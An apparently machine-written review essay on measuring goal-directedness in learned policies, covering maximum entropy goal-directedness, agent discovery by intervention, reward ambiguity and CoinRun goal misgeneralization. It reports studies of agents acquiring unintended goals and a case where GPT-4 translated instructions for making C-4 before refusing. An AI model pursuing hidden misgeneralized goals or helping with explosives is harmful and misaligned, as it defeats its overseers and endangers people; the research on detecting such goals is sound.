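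For example, two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 cm, and the best two out of five average 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's measuring skill would let it reach 17.1 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. It gained 1.5 cm over random picking out of a possible 2.1 cm, so its score is 1.5 ÷ 2.1 = 0.71. The 0.4 cm between 17.1 and 17.5 cm doesn't lower the score, because the model can't measure well enough to gain it.

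The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 3, 4 and 5 blocks and 30 runs per setting. The tasks were to measure the blocks, divide them into two towers of similar height, carry out such a plan despite disruptions, and do all of these together. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that involved measuring, they scored so close to 1 that the researchers couldn't be certain they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

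The scores differed from performance. No model did the planning task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they handled the building step as well as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building alone but did no better than the others on the full task, so their scores were lower. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which is some evidence for a stable trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its capabilities would have allowed.

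Some of the shortfall could come from models getting worse as the conversation grows longer. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length does not fully explain the shortfall. The method still assumes that a model applies more of its ability to a short subtask than to a long task. If it applied equally little to both, its measured ability would be too low and its score too high.

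It may not be possible to measure the ratio's denominator for a game-playing policy. A researcher can instruct a language model to measure one block and do nothing else, but a frozen CoinRun policy takes in a screen of pixels and has no input for a task. The researcher could start the game in a position where the agent only has to pick up the coin. But if the agent ran past the coin, it might be unable to collect coins, or nothing in its policy might favour them, and the ratio was supposed to distinguish these two cases. Training a copy of the network to collect coins would measure what the network can learn, not what the frozen policy can already do.

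Epsilon-greedy policies are a simple example of the same problem. An agent in CliffWorld with ε = 0.1 has a ratio of 1 if its random mistakes count as a limit on its abilities and a lower ratio if they count as a lack of effort, even though its behaviour is the same in both cases. The ratio is more promising for policies that take a goal as an input, because a researcher can give them subtasks if training covered goals of that kind.

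Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that allowing for capability could in theory handle their examples of a stone that can't move and a mouse that falls into a black hole whatever it does. But in both cases the actual, random and best possible returns are all equal, so the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. That is arguably more accurate than a MEG of 0, since these cases provide no evidence about goals, but it still isn't a measurement.

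### Scores on neural policies since 2024

Apart from work on Atari games, no later study appears to have published MEG scores for a trained neural network policy. Papers from 2025 and 2026 cite the measure but criticise it or compute something else. MacDermott and colleagues advise against the most obvious way to apply MEG to language models, which is to let the utility function depend on the text that the model writes. Any deterministic model would then get the highest possible score, because some utility function rewards exactly that text. They hoped instead to use utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input.

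Arghal and colleagues cite MEG but used other measures for their language model. Their experiments include a good control for difficulty. They reflected, rotated and transposed each grid, or swapped the start with the goal, which leaves the shortest route's length and the wall density unchanged. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's results. The same check would work for MEG in a grid without wind, where a lower score after a rotation couldn't be due to a harder task.

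They also found that some mistakes were not random. In some grids the model had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In other grids with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs. A score for reaching the goal would count the detours as noise, like an epsilon-greedy agent's random moves. Unknown-utility MEG could in principle detect the attraction to keys, if the search worked well enough and the utility function could depend on whether the agent has the key.

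## Finding agents by changing the environment and watching for adaptation

The researchers discovered the language model's attraction to keys by removing the door from the grid but leaving the key. Kenton and colleagues use changes of this kind to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit fits this definition because it would choose other prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock in the pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

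This method was originally meant to check causal influence diagrams, which show how variables in a situation affect each other and mark some of them as an agent's decisions and goals. Researchers use these diagrams to work out an AI system's incentives before anyone trains it. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes running experiments on the system to find out whether its diagram is accurate.

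### A mouse on ice

The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a row of three squares with a mouse in the middle. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by arriving on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead:

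0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left is worth 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. Moving the cheese swaps the values of choosing left and right, and so does making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of choosing right | Value of choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
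| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If p is the chance of ending up on the chosen side and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right, the advantage of right over left is (2p − 1) × (2q − 1). With both changes at once, right is therefore the better choice again.

Kenton and colleagues represent the example as a causal graph, with an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. An arrow means that setting the first variable from outside, which is called an intervention, changes the second even when everything else stays fixed. Moving the mouse by hand to the right-hand square changes its chance of getting the cheese but not the direction it had chosen, so there is no arrow from position back to choice.

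To represent a change in how the world works, the graph needs a mechanism variable for each of these three variables, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanisms are the slipperiness of the ice for position, the probability q for getting the cheese, and the mouse's policy for the choice. Causal modelling usually assumes that mechanisms are independent. For example, the physical law relating air temperature to altitude is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. A mouse that learns violates this assumption, because changing the slipperiness or q changes its policy. The graph with mechanisms, which Kenton and colleagues call a mechanised causal graph, therefore has an arrow from each of those two mechanisms to the policy.

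The mouse can adapt only if it has a chance to learn about the change. Suppose a researcher puts it on the ice many times and it can learn only from earlier trials. Moving the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse has settled into a habit, is an intervention on an ordinary variable, and the mouse can't react to it. If the researcher instead puts the cheese on the new side in nearly every trial, which is an intervention on a mechanism, the mouse can learn to go the other way. To measure the policy, the researcher waits until the mouse's behaviour settles and then counts its choices. An exact measurement would take infinitely many trials.

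### From experiments to decisions and goals

The discovery procedure tests each ordered pair of variables by holding all the others fixed, varying the first and checking whether the second changes. It requires no prior assumption about which variable is a decision. The mouse example has six variables, counting the mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test.

Ruling out an arrow requires testing more than one setting of the other variables. When p is 0.5, each choice is worth 0.5 wherever the cheese is, so the mouse has no reason to respond when the cheese moves. The procedure has to try other values of p to establish that the cheese's location doesn't affect the policy, and the number of interventions needed grows quickly with the number of variables.

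The resulting graph for the mouse has arrows to the policy from both the ice and the cheese. These arrows look alike, although the ice matters to the mouse only as a means of getting cheese. The procedure tells them apart by cutting links. If the researcher gives the mouse cheese half the time regardless of its position, the slipperiness of the ice no longer affects how much cheese the mouse gets, so the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Its response to the cheese mechanism can't be removed this way, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the graph and so there is no link to cut.

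Another check is to make the mouse slide to a random square whatever it chooses. Its choice then has no effect, so it should stop adapting to the cheese. This check excludes things that change along with the environment for some other reason. Suppose a lamp's wiring makes it turn green more often when someone sets the cheese dispenser to favour the right. The lamp responds to the dispenser's setting, but it would respond in the same way if its colour affected nothing, so it isn't making a decision.

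An arrow that passes both checks is called terminal. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. In the mouse example, the procedure labels the choice as a decision, getting the cheese as a utility, and position as neither. When there are several decisions and utilities, terminal arrows connect those that belong to the same agent.

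### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the true diagram, including every arrow, decision and utility, under five assumptions. The most demanding is that agents respond optimally to every intervention, in every situation they might face. Agents must also break ties between equally good policies in a fixed order, so that they never switch between them for no reason. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Only decisions may have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows. Finally, every decision must have a possible effect on at least one of its agent's own utilities, and separate agents must not share a utility.

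Reinforcement learning seldom meets the first two conditions. Training in a large environment usually stops short of the optimum, and two runs with different random starting parameters can settle on different routes of equal length. In the nine-square grid, one mouse might learn up, up, right, right and another right, right, up, up, with the cheese in the same corner both times. A researcher who compared one run before a change with one run after it could mistake such a difference for adaptation. Training several times in each version of the environment would show whether the policies differ more between versions than within them.

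Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the procedure will find a decision. The graph must include something that the decision affects and that matters enough to shape the system's behaviour, and the available interventions must change the best policy in a way the system can respond to. Under these conditions alone, the procedure may also label things as decisions when they are not.

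The theorem assumes a system that already contains optimising agents and proves that the procedure finds them. It does not independently establish that anything passing the tests should be called an agent. Whether passing the tests is enough depends on how good the definition of an agent is.

The procedure can give wrong answers when its assumptions are broken. In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it has to infer, and because both have the same utility, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. The result can also depend on how detailed the graph is. In actor-critic training, a common reinforcement learning method, a "critic" estimates the reward for each action and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose one. In a detailed graph, the procedure finds two agents, an actor that maximises the critic's estimate and a critic that minimises its own error.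 A coarser graph that leaves out the critic contains only one agent, which maximises reward. In the comments on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton expects that simplifying a graph this way will preserve whether it contains an agent, even if the number of agents changes, but had no results on this.

### What changes when training stops

Kenton and colleagues consider a training process an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. They apply the same reasoning to a thermostat. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat still switches it on when the room gets cold, and makes the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so they count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

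"Adapt" has a stricter meaning here than in some other definitions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* uses four conditions, including that a system adaptively selects its outputs based on its inputs in pursuit of a goal. A thermostat that heats a cold room and leaves a warm one alone arguably meets that condition. For Kenton and colleagues, the thermostat would count as adapting only if the rule connecting temperature to heating changed.

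A researcher can test a training process by changing the environment, training again from scratch and comparing the policies. If the researcher moved the cheese to the bottom-right corner of the nine-square grid and retrained, the new mouse would go there. If the reward no longer depended on the cheese, moving the cheese would no longer change the trained policy, so the procedure would label the reward as the utility and the cheese as a means to it.

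This result is little evidence of what the frozen policy learned. Retraining would give the same result whether the original mouse had learned to seek the cheese or the top-right corner, because the test concerns what training optimises, and the reward was the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues argue that the creation process is often what matters for detecting goal-directed behaviour, since simple agents derive much of their goal-directedness from it. That is a good reason to study the process if training will continue, but a frozen policy's behaviour in a new setting depends on what it has already learned.

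Testing a frozen policy is often uninformative because a policy that sees only the current state will choose the same action in that state however the consequences have changed. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) includes test environments where this is a serious problem. In the simplest kind, a hidden setting of +1 or −1 multiplies every action before it takes effect, so the same command produces opposite movements in different episodes. The icy floor can have a similar effect on the mouse. A mouse that always chooses right gets the cheese 70% of the time on the ordinary ice and 30% on the very slippery ice. If each kind of ice is equally likely, its average is 50%, the same as choosing at random. Such a test can measure how much performance a policy loses, but the policy would fail to adapt whether or not it had a goal.

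### Frozen networks that still learn

Some networks take a record of their recent experience as input and improve as the record grows, even though their parameters are frozen. This is called in-context reinforcement learning. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that, since the parameters stay the same, the network must be carrying out some reinforcement learning process whenever it reads the record.

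*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) reports a clear case of adaptation. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on random MDPs with nine states. They then froze its weights and put it in a three-by-three cliff-walking grid. Its training had included no grids. The network used its experience there to update a set of value estimates 100 times. The resulting policy reached the goal in all 32 test episodes and took on average 0.06 steps more than the optimal 4.50.

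This is close to the experiment that the definition requires, because the same frozen network arrives at different policies in environments with different rules. To complete the experiment, a researcher could swap the effects of "left" and "right" in the grid and check whether the network's choices reverse after another 100 updates. *Zeva* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. Its policy records each situation, its action and the observed effect, and uses this record to choose later actions while its parameters stay fixed.

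In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' forum post, Tom Everitt, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, distinguishes systems that merely inherit agency from proper agents. He says a spinal reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers, while humans are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. A network that learns in context seems to be at least partly a proper agent, since, unlike an ordinary frozen Q-learning table, it can adapt without further training.

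### Reversing the direction given to a fixed policy

Some policies take a goal as an input, so researchers can change the goal without retraining. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks that receive the robot's full physical state and a direction and distance to the goal. Another network, which learns from the robot's own journeys, computes the direction and distance in a representation that partly captures the routes around walls, rather than in ordinary map coordinates.

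To find out whether the policies used the direction, the researchers reversed it and left everything else unchanged, including the distance. They tested three trained policies on a wheeled robot in a U-shaped maze, with 42 pairs of start and goal and four initial headings. The robot reached the goal in 45.8% of trials with the correct direction and 0.2% with the reversed one, or 231 and 1 out of 504 if they ran each combination once. Success also fell substantially when the direction was at right angles to the correct one, pointed to the wrong goal or was set to zero.

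In another task, a robot had to push a puck to a target. Reversing the direction cut its success rate from 35.9% to 2.9%. The robot still touched the puck often, so the policy had not simply broken down on an unusual input.

Swaminathan and colleagues also tried a gentler change on three policies that steered a point through a maze. They replaced the final goal with a midpoint on the shortest path to it and measured how similar the policy's action was to its original action, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The average similarity was 0.79 with the midpoint and −0.07 with a target at the same distance but off the path. So the policies largely kept their course only when the substitute goal was on the way to the original one.

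These experiments are a rare case of direct intervention on fixed neural policies, and they provide good evidence that the supplied direction influences the robot's behaviour. They are weaker evidence of agency in Kenton and colleagues' sense, because a simple reflex could pass the same test. Suppose someone paints an arrow on the ice pointing to the cheese, and the mouse always goes where the arrow points. It gets the cheese 75% of the time. Reversing the arrow cuts this to 25%, but it changes only the input to the mouse's policy, which is still "follow the arrow".

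Changing the consequences would be a harder test. Suppose the arrow stays correct but the ice now carries the mouse to the wrong side three times out of four. A mouse that wants cheese and can learn from experience will start going against the arrow, while one that only follows arrows will get the cheese 25% of the time. The equivalent for the maze robot would be to swap left and right in its steering while still giving it the correct direction. The policy has no record of its earlier commands, so it couldn't discover the swap and would give the same commands as before in any given state.

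The input test rules out a policy that heads for the same place whatever goal it receives. MacDermott and colleagues point out that predictive scores capture the full goal-directedness of a policy that follows instructions only if the utility function depends on the instruction as well as the outcome. A robot that visits a different corner each time may look aimless to an observer who doesn't know where it was told to go.

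### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition and comes closest to applying it to learned systems. Its test is whether a system would behave differently if some outcome were guaranteed. For example, a recommender might show addictive videos because they keep the user watching. If the user were certain to keep watching anyway, other videos would work just as well, so keeping the user watching was the recommender's reason for choosing the addictive ones.

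The researchers applied this test to published results on CoinRun. The agent that ignored misplaced coins did so even when one was right in front of it, so by this test it didn't intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. A full test would have to check every minimal set of outcomes that included getting the coin, which the researchers consider infeasible in practice.

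They also tested the language model GPT-4 by rewriting its prompts. In one case, a user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another case, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word, but kept trying if the user said "apple".

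Another example shows how an intervention can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. The researchers suggest that the extra sentence may instead have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or changed the balance between helpfulness and avoiding harm. A prompt that guarantees an outcome also gives the model new information, and the test can't separate the two effects.

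All these tests changed what a frozen network received as input. The coin in CoinRun is part of the picture, and the ambulance is a sentence in the prompt. *The Reasons that Agents Act* argues that GPT-4 adapts well enough to its prompts to be treated approximately as an agent that responds optimally to interventions, but it also says it is unclear how far this is true of language models. No published study appears to have run Kenton and colleagues' discovery algorithms on a learned policy.

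### Who decides what counts as a mechanism

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, later developed maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) with others, and they list several objections to the earlier method. The most serious concerns mechanism variables. In the corridor example, the cheese's location can be modelled either as an ordinary variable that the mouse sees before it moves or as a mechanism variable that determines how the mouse's move affects whether it gets the cheese. These are essentially the same causal model, but the discovery procedure finds an agent only in the version with mechanism labels, whereas MEG is the same for both.

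Kenton and colleagues say that the procedure doesn't choose the variables. They advise the modeller to make clear how to measure and intervene on each variable and its mechanism, and to avoid variables whose values rule one another out. They also show that the labels "decision" and "utility" depend on what the graph includes. For example, if a graph includes a designer's blueprint, the thermometer made from it and whether the thermometer reads correctly, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the graph omits the blueprint, and the utility if it omits whether the reading is correct.

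Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of AI, raised the problem of applying the definition to physical systems in the discussion of the forum post by Kenton and colleagues. Applying it requires deciding whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant that fights has any representation of saving its queen. Carey doubts that such questions have objectively right answers, and thinks the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them.

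Everitt replied that repeated interaction provides a natural division. The paper's example is a gambler, or an algorithm, that repeatedly chooses between slot machines. The policy in the second round depends on the choice and payout in the first. If we leave the first round's choice and payout out of the graph, the path through them becomes a direct arrow from the machine's payout rule to the policy. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds then gives a mechanised graph. The payout rule and the policy are mechanisms because, unlike a single choice or payout, they carry over from round to round.

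This answer works well for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the environment's rules stay the same from one episode to the next and training changes the policy between them, but less well for a network that learns in context. If the network's policy is the rule that maps the current state to an action, it changes with experience and the network may count as an agent, but if it is the rule that maps the whole record of experience to an action, it never changes. A commenter in a longer version of the thread on Kenton and colleagues' post similarly argues that people can change their policy after a single event, so it can be wrong to assume that policies stay fixed during one interaction.

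MacDermott and colleagues also object that the verdict is binary. A mouse that adapts when the cheese moves counts as an agent whether or not it also learns about the ice. They add that the algorithm is theoretical, whereas their own method is straightforward to implement. Everitt largely accepts this last point, saying that the work's primary value is conceptual clarification. A follow-up in the thread adds that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, but that it helps to know which experiment would settle the question. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it provides no data on trained policies.

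MEG has the opposite weakness, as MacDermott and colleagues concede. It describes behaviour in one environment and may not carry over to another. They suggest calculating it across deliberately altered environments, which might separate true goals from those that happen to fit the behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

In the icy floor example, a mouse that always chooses right scores the maximum of 0.69 nats in the original environment, where right is the better choice. It also scores 0.69 after the cheese moves, because reliable failure scores as high as reliable success. A mouse that adapts scores 0.69 in both environments too, so scores computed separately for each environment don't distinguish the two mice.

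Now suppose that each version is equally likely and the mouse can see which one it is in. Always going right gives an average return of 0.50, the same as moving at random, so MEG is 0. A mouse that adapts gets 0.70 and scores 0.69 nats. A mouse that chooses correctly in the original version but switches only half the time after the change gets 0.60 and scores 0.13 nats. MEG can therefore measure the degree of adaptation, not just whether it occurs.

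The calculation assumes that the mouse can detect the change. If it can't tell which version it is in, every policy has an average return of 0.50 and scores 0, even one that would go left if the mouse knew about the change. A researcher would therefore have to signal the change in the policy's inputs, but a policy trained in only one version has had no reason to learn what such a signal means.

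## Why behaviour alone does not fix the reward function

A mouse that always goes right on the icy floor may want the cheese, may want to be on the right, or may want nothing at all. Its behaviour fits many reward functions, a problem known in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as reward ambiguity. Ng and Russell (2000) called it degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, one of the first papers in the field, and considered it a key issue for all of their algorithms. Some kinds of reward ambiguity make a goal-directedness score meaningless, though others don't change it.

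### Different rewards, same behaviour

The simplest reward function that fits any behaviour is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because all policies earn the same reward. Ng and Russell suggested choosing, among the reward functions that fit, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse ones. This excludes the zero reward but doesn't show that the agent has the reward function chosen this way.

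Adding the same number to every reward usually doesn't change the best plan either. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this constant as something that observing expert policies alone cannot determine. The constant has no effect if episodes never end or always have the same length, but it matters when the agent can end an episode early. In the nine-square grid, the mouse loses 1 point per move, so it hurries to the cheese. If we added 2 points to every move, each move would earn 1 point and the best plan would be to stay away from the cheese for as long as possible.

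Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is always harmless. Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It gives every state a potential Φ, which must be zero where the episode ends, and adjusts the reward for each move:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential of a square is minus the number of moves from there to the cheese. The mouse then loses no points for a move towards the cheese, instead of 1. It still loses 1 for bumping into a wall, and it loses 2 for moving away. The adjustment for each move away cancels the adjustment for a move closer, so every route to the cheese gains 4 points overall, even though the new reward function seems to encourage progress and the old one rewarded only arrival. The total for the shortest route rises from 6 to 10, and the total for a route with one bump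 rises from 5 to 9. A mouse that plans ahead would behave identically under both functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues such changes and credits Ng, Harada and Russell with proving in 1999 that potential shaping always preserves the optimal policies.

A record of behaviour also reveals little about the rewards in places where the agent never goes. The mouse that always moves up, up, right, right misses four of the nine squares. Each lies on another shortest route to the cheese, so a bonus there would make that route better than the mouse's own. But a penalty of 1 point there fits the mouse's behaviour as well as a penalty of 1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the trajectories of an optimal policy put almost no limit on the rewards in states it doesn't visit,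 as long as those rewards wouldn't make it worth going there.

Mistakes reduce the ambiguity. If we know that a mouse in the corridor is soft-optimal with β = 1, and it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, then getting the cheese must be worth log(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39 points more to it than missing the cheese. If the mouse never made mistakes, we could infer only that getting the cheese is worth more to it than missing it. Skalse and colleagues find that a soft-optimal policy with a known β determines the reward function except for potential shaping and how the reward is divided among chance outcomes. An optimal policy narrows down the reward function much less. But we don't know β for a trained network, and the network's mistakes may not follow the soft-optimal rule.

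### Opposite goals and the same acts

All of this assumes that the agent is at least trying to do well by its own reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A mouse that always goes to the cheese could be any of these:

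| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| Cheese is good | Choose the best action |
| Cheese is bad | Choose the worst action |
| Nothing matters | Go to the cheese, whatever the rewards |
| 1 point for each action the mouse in fact takes | Choose the action with the highest immediate reward |

Moving the cheese doesn't help here. The mouse that hates cheese and always chooses its worst action follows the cheese wherever it goes.

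Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. "Cheese is good, choose the best" and "cheese is bad, choose the worst" differ by only two minus signs, so they are almost equally long. The description in the bottom row of the table is also short. If a program computes the mouse's policy from its real goal and its real planner, a few more instructions turn it into "1 point for whatever this program would do". This is the interpreter problem from the comparison of agents and devices, with the planner now hidden inside the reward function.

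Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with assistants that infer what people want. An assistant that knows nothing about someone's reward function risks a large loss whatever policy it follows, because some reward function makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. They conclude that the observer must add normative assumptions, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They also conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that the explanation of human behaviour that people would endorse is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every systematic bias.

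The problem is milder for a trained policy than for a person because we know how the policy was trained. Training changed the network to earn more reward, so the policy is unlikely to be a planner that always chooses the worst action. But we still can't tell which goal the network acquired among those that agreed with the training reward.

### When an unknown goal prevents measurement

An observer who can't tell which of several reward functions a policy is optimising can sometimes still measure how goal-directed the policy is. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time has a maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of 0.19 nats whether the candidate goal is getting the cheese or avoiding it, and whatever the scale of the rewards. Potential shaping doesn't change the score either, because it adds the same amount to the return of every policy.

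A measure of goal-directedness fails when the candidate goals include a perfect fit for every policy. If utility may depend on the mouse's actions as well as its location, we can set the utility of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the mouse takes it. At β = 1, the soft-optimal forecast is the mouse's own policy, and no forecast can be more accurate. MEG then equals the maximum possible entropy minus the policy's entropy, so it measures only how predictable the mouse is.

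MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy has the maximum score for a goal about its own actions. In the four-move grid, each of the 256 possible sequences scores 5.55 nats if the mouse always follows it. A mouse that pushes against the left-hand wall four times scores as high as one that walks to the cheese. The score is still well defined, and two observers would agree on it, but it does not measure whether the mouse is pursuing a goal.

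### Keeping trivial goals out

MacDermott and colleagues solve this by letting the utility function depend on states but not on actions. This works only to the extent that the chosen variables don't reveal the actions. The corridor mouse that always turns right has a MEG of 0 for the cheese, but if the utility function may depend on the mouse's position, "be on the right" becomes a possible goal and the score rises to 0.69. In the four-move grid, the mouse that pushes against the wall stays in its starting corner. Any sequence made up only of left and down moves keeps it there. These make up 16 of the 256 sequences, so the mouse scores log(256 ÷ 16) = 2.77 nats for the goal of staying in the corner.

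Leaving out variables can also hide a goal. Suppose the mouse in the corridor follows a lamp that someone moves from side to side at random. It scores 0.69 for reaching the lamp and 0 for the cheese, so an observer who records only the cheese would see no sign of a goal. The score can also change if a variable is recorded with two possible values instead of twenty. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

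One alternative is to penalise complex utility functions, as Kosoy's measure and the universal version of Orseau and colleagues' method do to deal with contrived goals. The observer then has to choose a language for the descriptions and decide how heavily to weigh length and computing time.

Xu and Rivera prefer sparse rewards, which excludes a reward function that assigns a value to each of the 500 actions in a Taxi policy. The observer chooses how many states may have a reward, and which ones. But potential shaping can make a sparse reward function dense without changing which policies are optimal. For example, a reward function that gives 10 points for the cheese and nothing else has a reward in only one place. Shaping it by distance gives almost every move a nonzero reward. The policy alone therefore can't determine whether its goal is sparse, and an observer can ask only whether some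 sparse reward function fits.

All three remedies replace the question "does any goal explain this policy?" with "does any goal of this kind explain it?" Readers can easily check a choice of variables: they can see that a score refers to the agent's position, and object that it should have included the lamp. It's much harder to tell how a programming language or a distribution of random rewards has influenced a result.

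### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun provides an example of reward ambiguity in a trained neural network. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left, and its only reward is 10 points for getting the coin, which ends the episode. In these levels the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and reaching the end were the same event.

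MEG would give the two goals the same score on these levels. It depends on the policy only through expected utility, and every policy, skilled or random, has the same expected utility whether the utility function rewards reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level. Adding more levels of the same kind wouldn't help. A search for an unknown utility function might return either goal, depending on where the search started.

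In the corridor, one mouse always goes right and another follows the cheese, though both can see where the cheese is. The two goals lead to different behaviour as soon as the cheese is no longer on the right.

| How often the cheese is on the right | Always goes right: MEG for cheese | Always goes right: MEG for being on the right | Follows cheese: MEG for cheese | Follows cheese: MEG for being on the right |
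|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The mice never change, but their scores for a given goal range from 0 to 0.69. A MEG score therefore has to be reported with the distribution of situations used to compute it. In the 99% row, the scores for the two goals differ by only 0.056 nats per trial, but over 100 trials the difference adds up to 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1 in favour of the right goal.

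Langosco and colleagues compared their trained agent, which neglected misplaced coins, with an agent that couldn't see coins and would hit them only by accident. The trained agent hit the coin slightly more often, so the coin may have had a weak influence on it. "Wants the coin" and "wants to reach the end" might therefore both be slightly wrong as descriptions of its goal.

Moving the coin also left it unclear whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

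Looking inside the network would have suggested a different goal. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with an actor-critic method, then showed the critic, which estimates future reward, 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the actor went straight on. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted that it would stop there.

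Rajcic and Søgaard give another reason to doubt that network internals will easily settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. But the tasks only involved separating clusters of points, so the result is weak evidence about policies that act in an environment.

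Experimenters can also remove the ambiguity during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning, without reward, in levels where the coin had moved, and that generalised to the coin. Those levels show that the coin and the end of the level are different things, but not which one to pursue, so the preference for the coin must have come from assumptions built into the learning algorithm.

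### A high score for the wrong goal

The gridworld test by Langosco and colleagues separates how goal-directed an agent is from what its goal is. They used the agent and device mixtures from Orseau and colleagues in a 20-by-20 grid. A script, not a trained policy, generated the trajectories to imitate different ways of generalising. The figures for the two mixtures are again negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

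| Scripted behaviour | Device | Agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual square, walks there | 20.8 | 5.7 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, walks to the usual square | 30 | 14.1 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, walks to the new square | 30.5 | 10.5 | 0.9999 |
| New starting point, wanders unless it meets the familiar route | 69 | 72 | 0.0674 |

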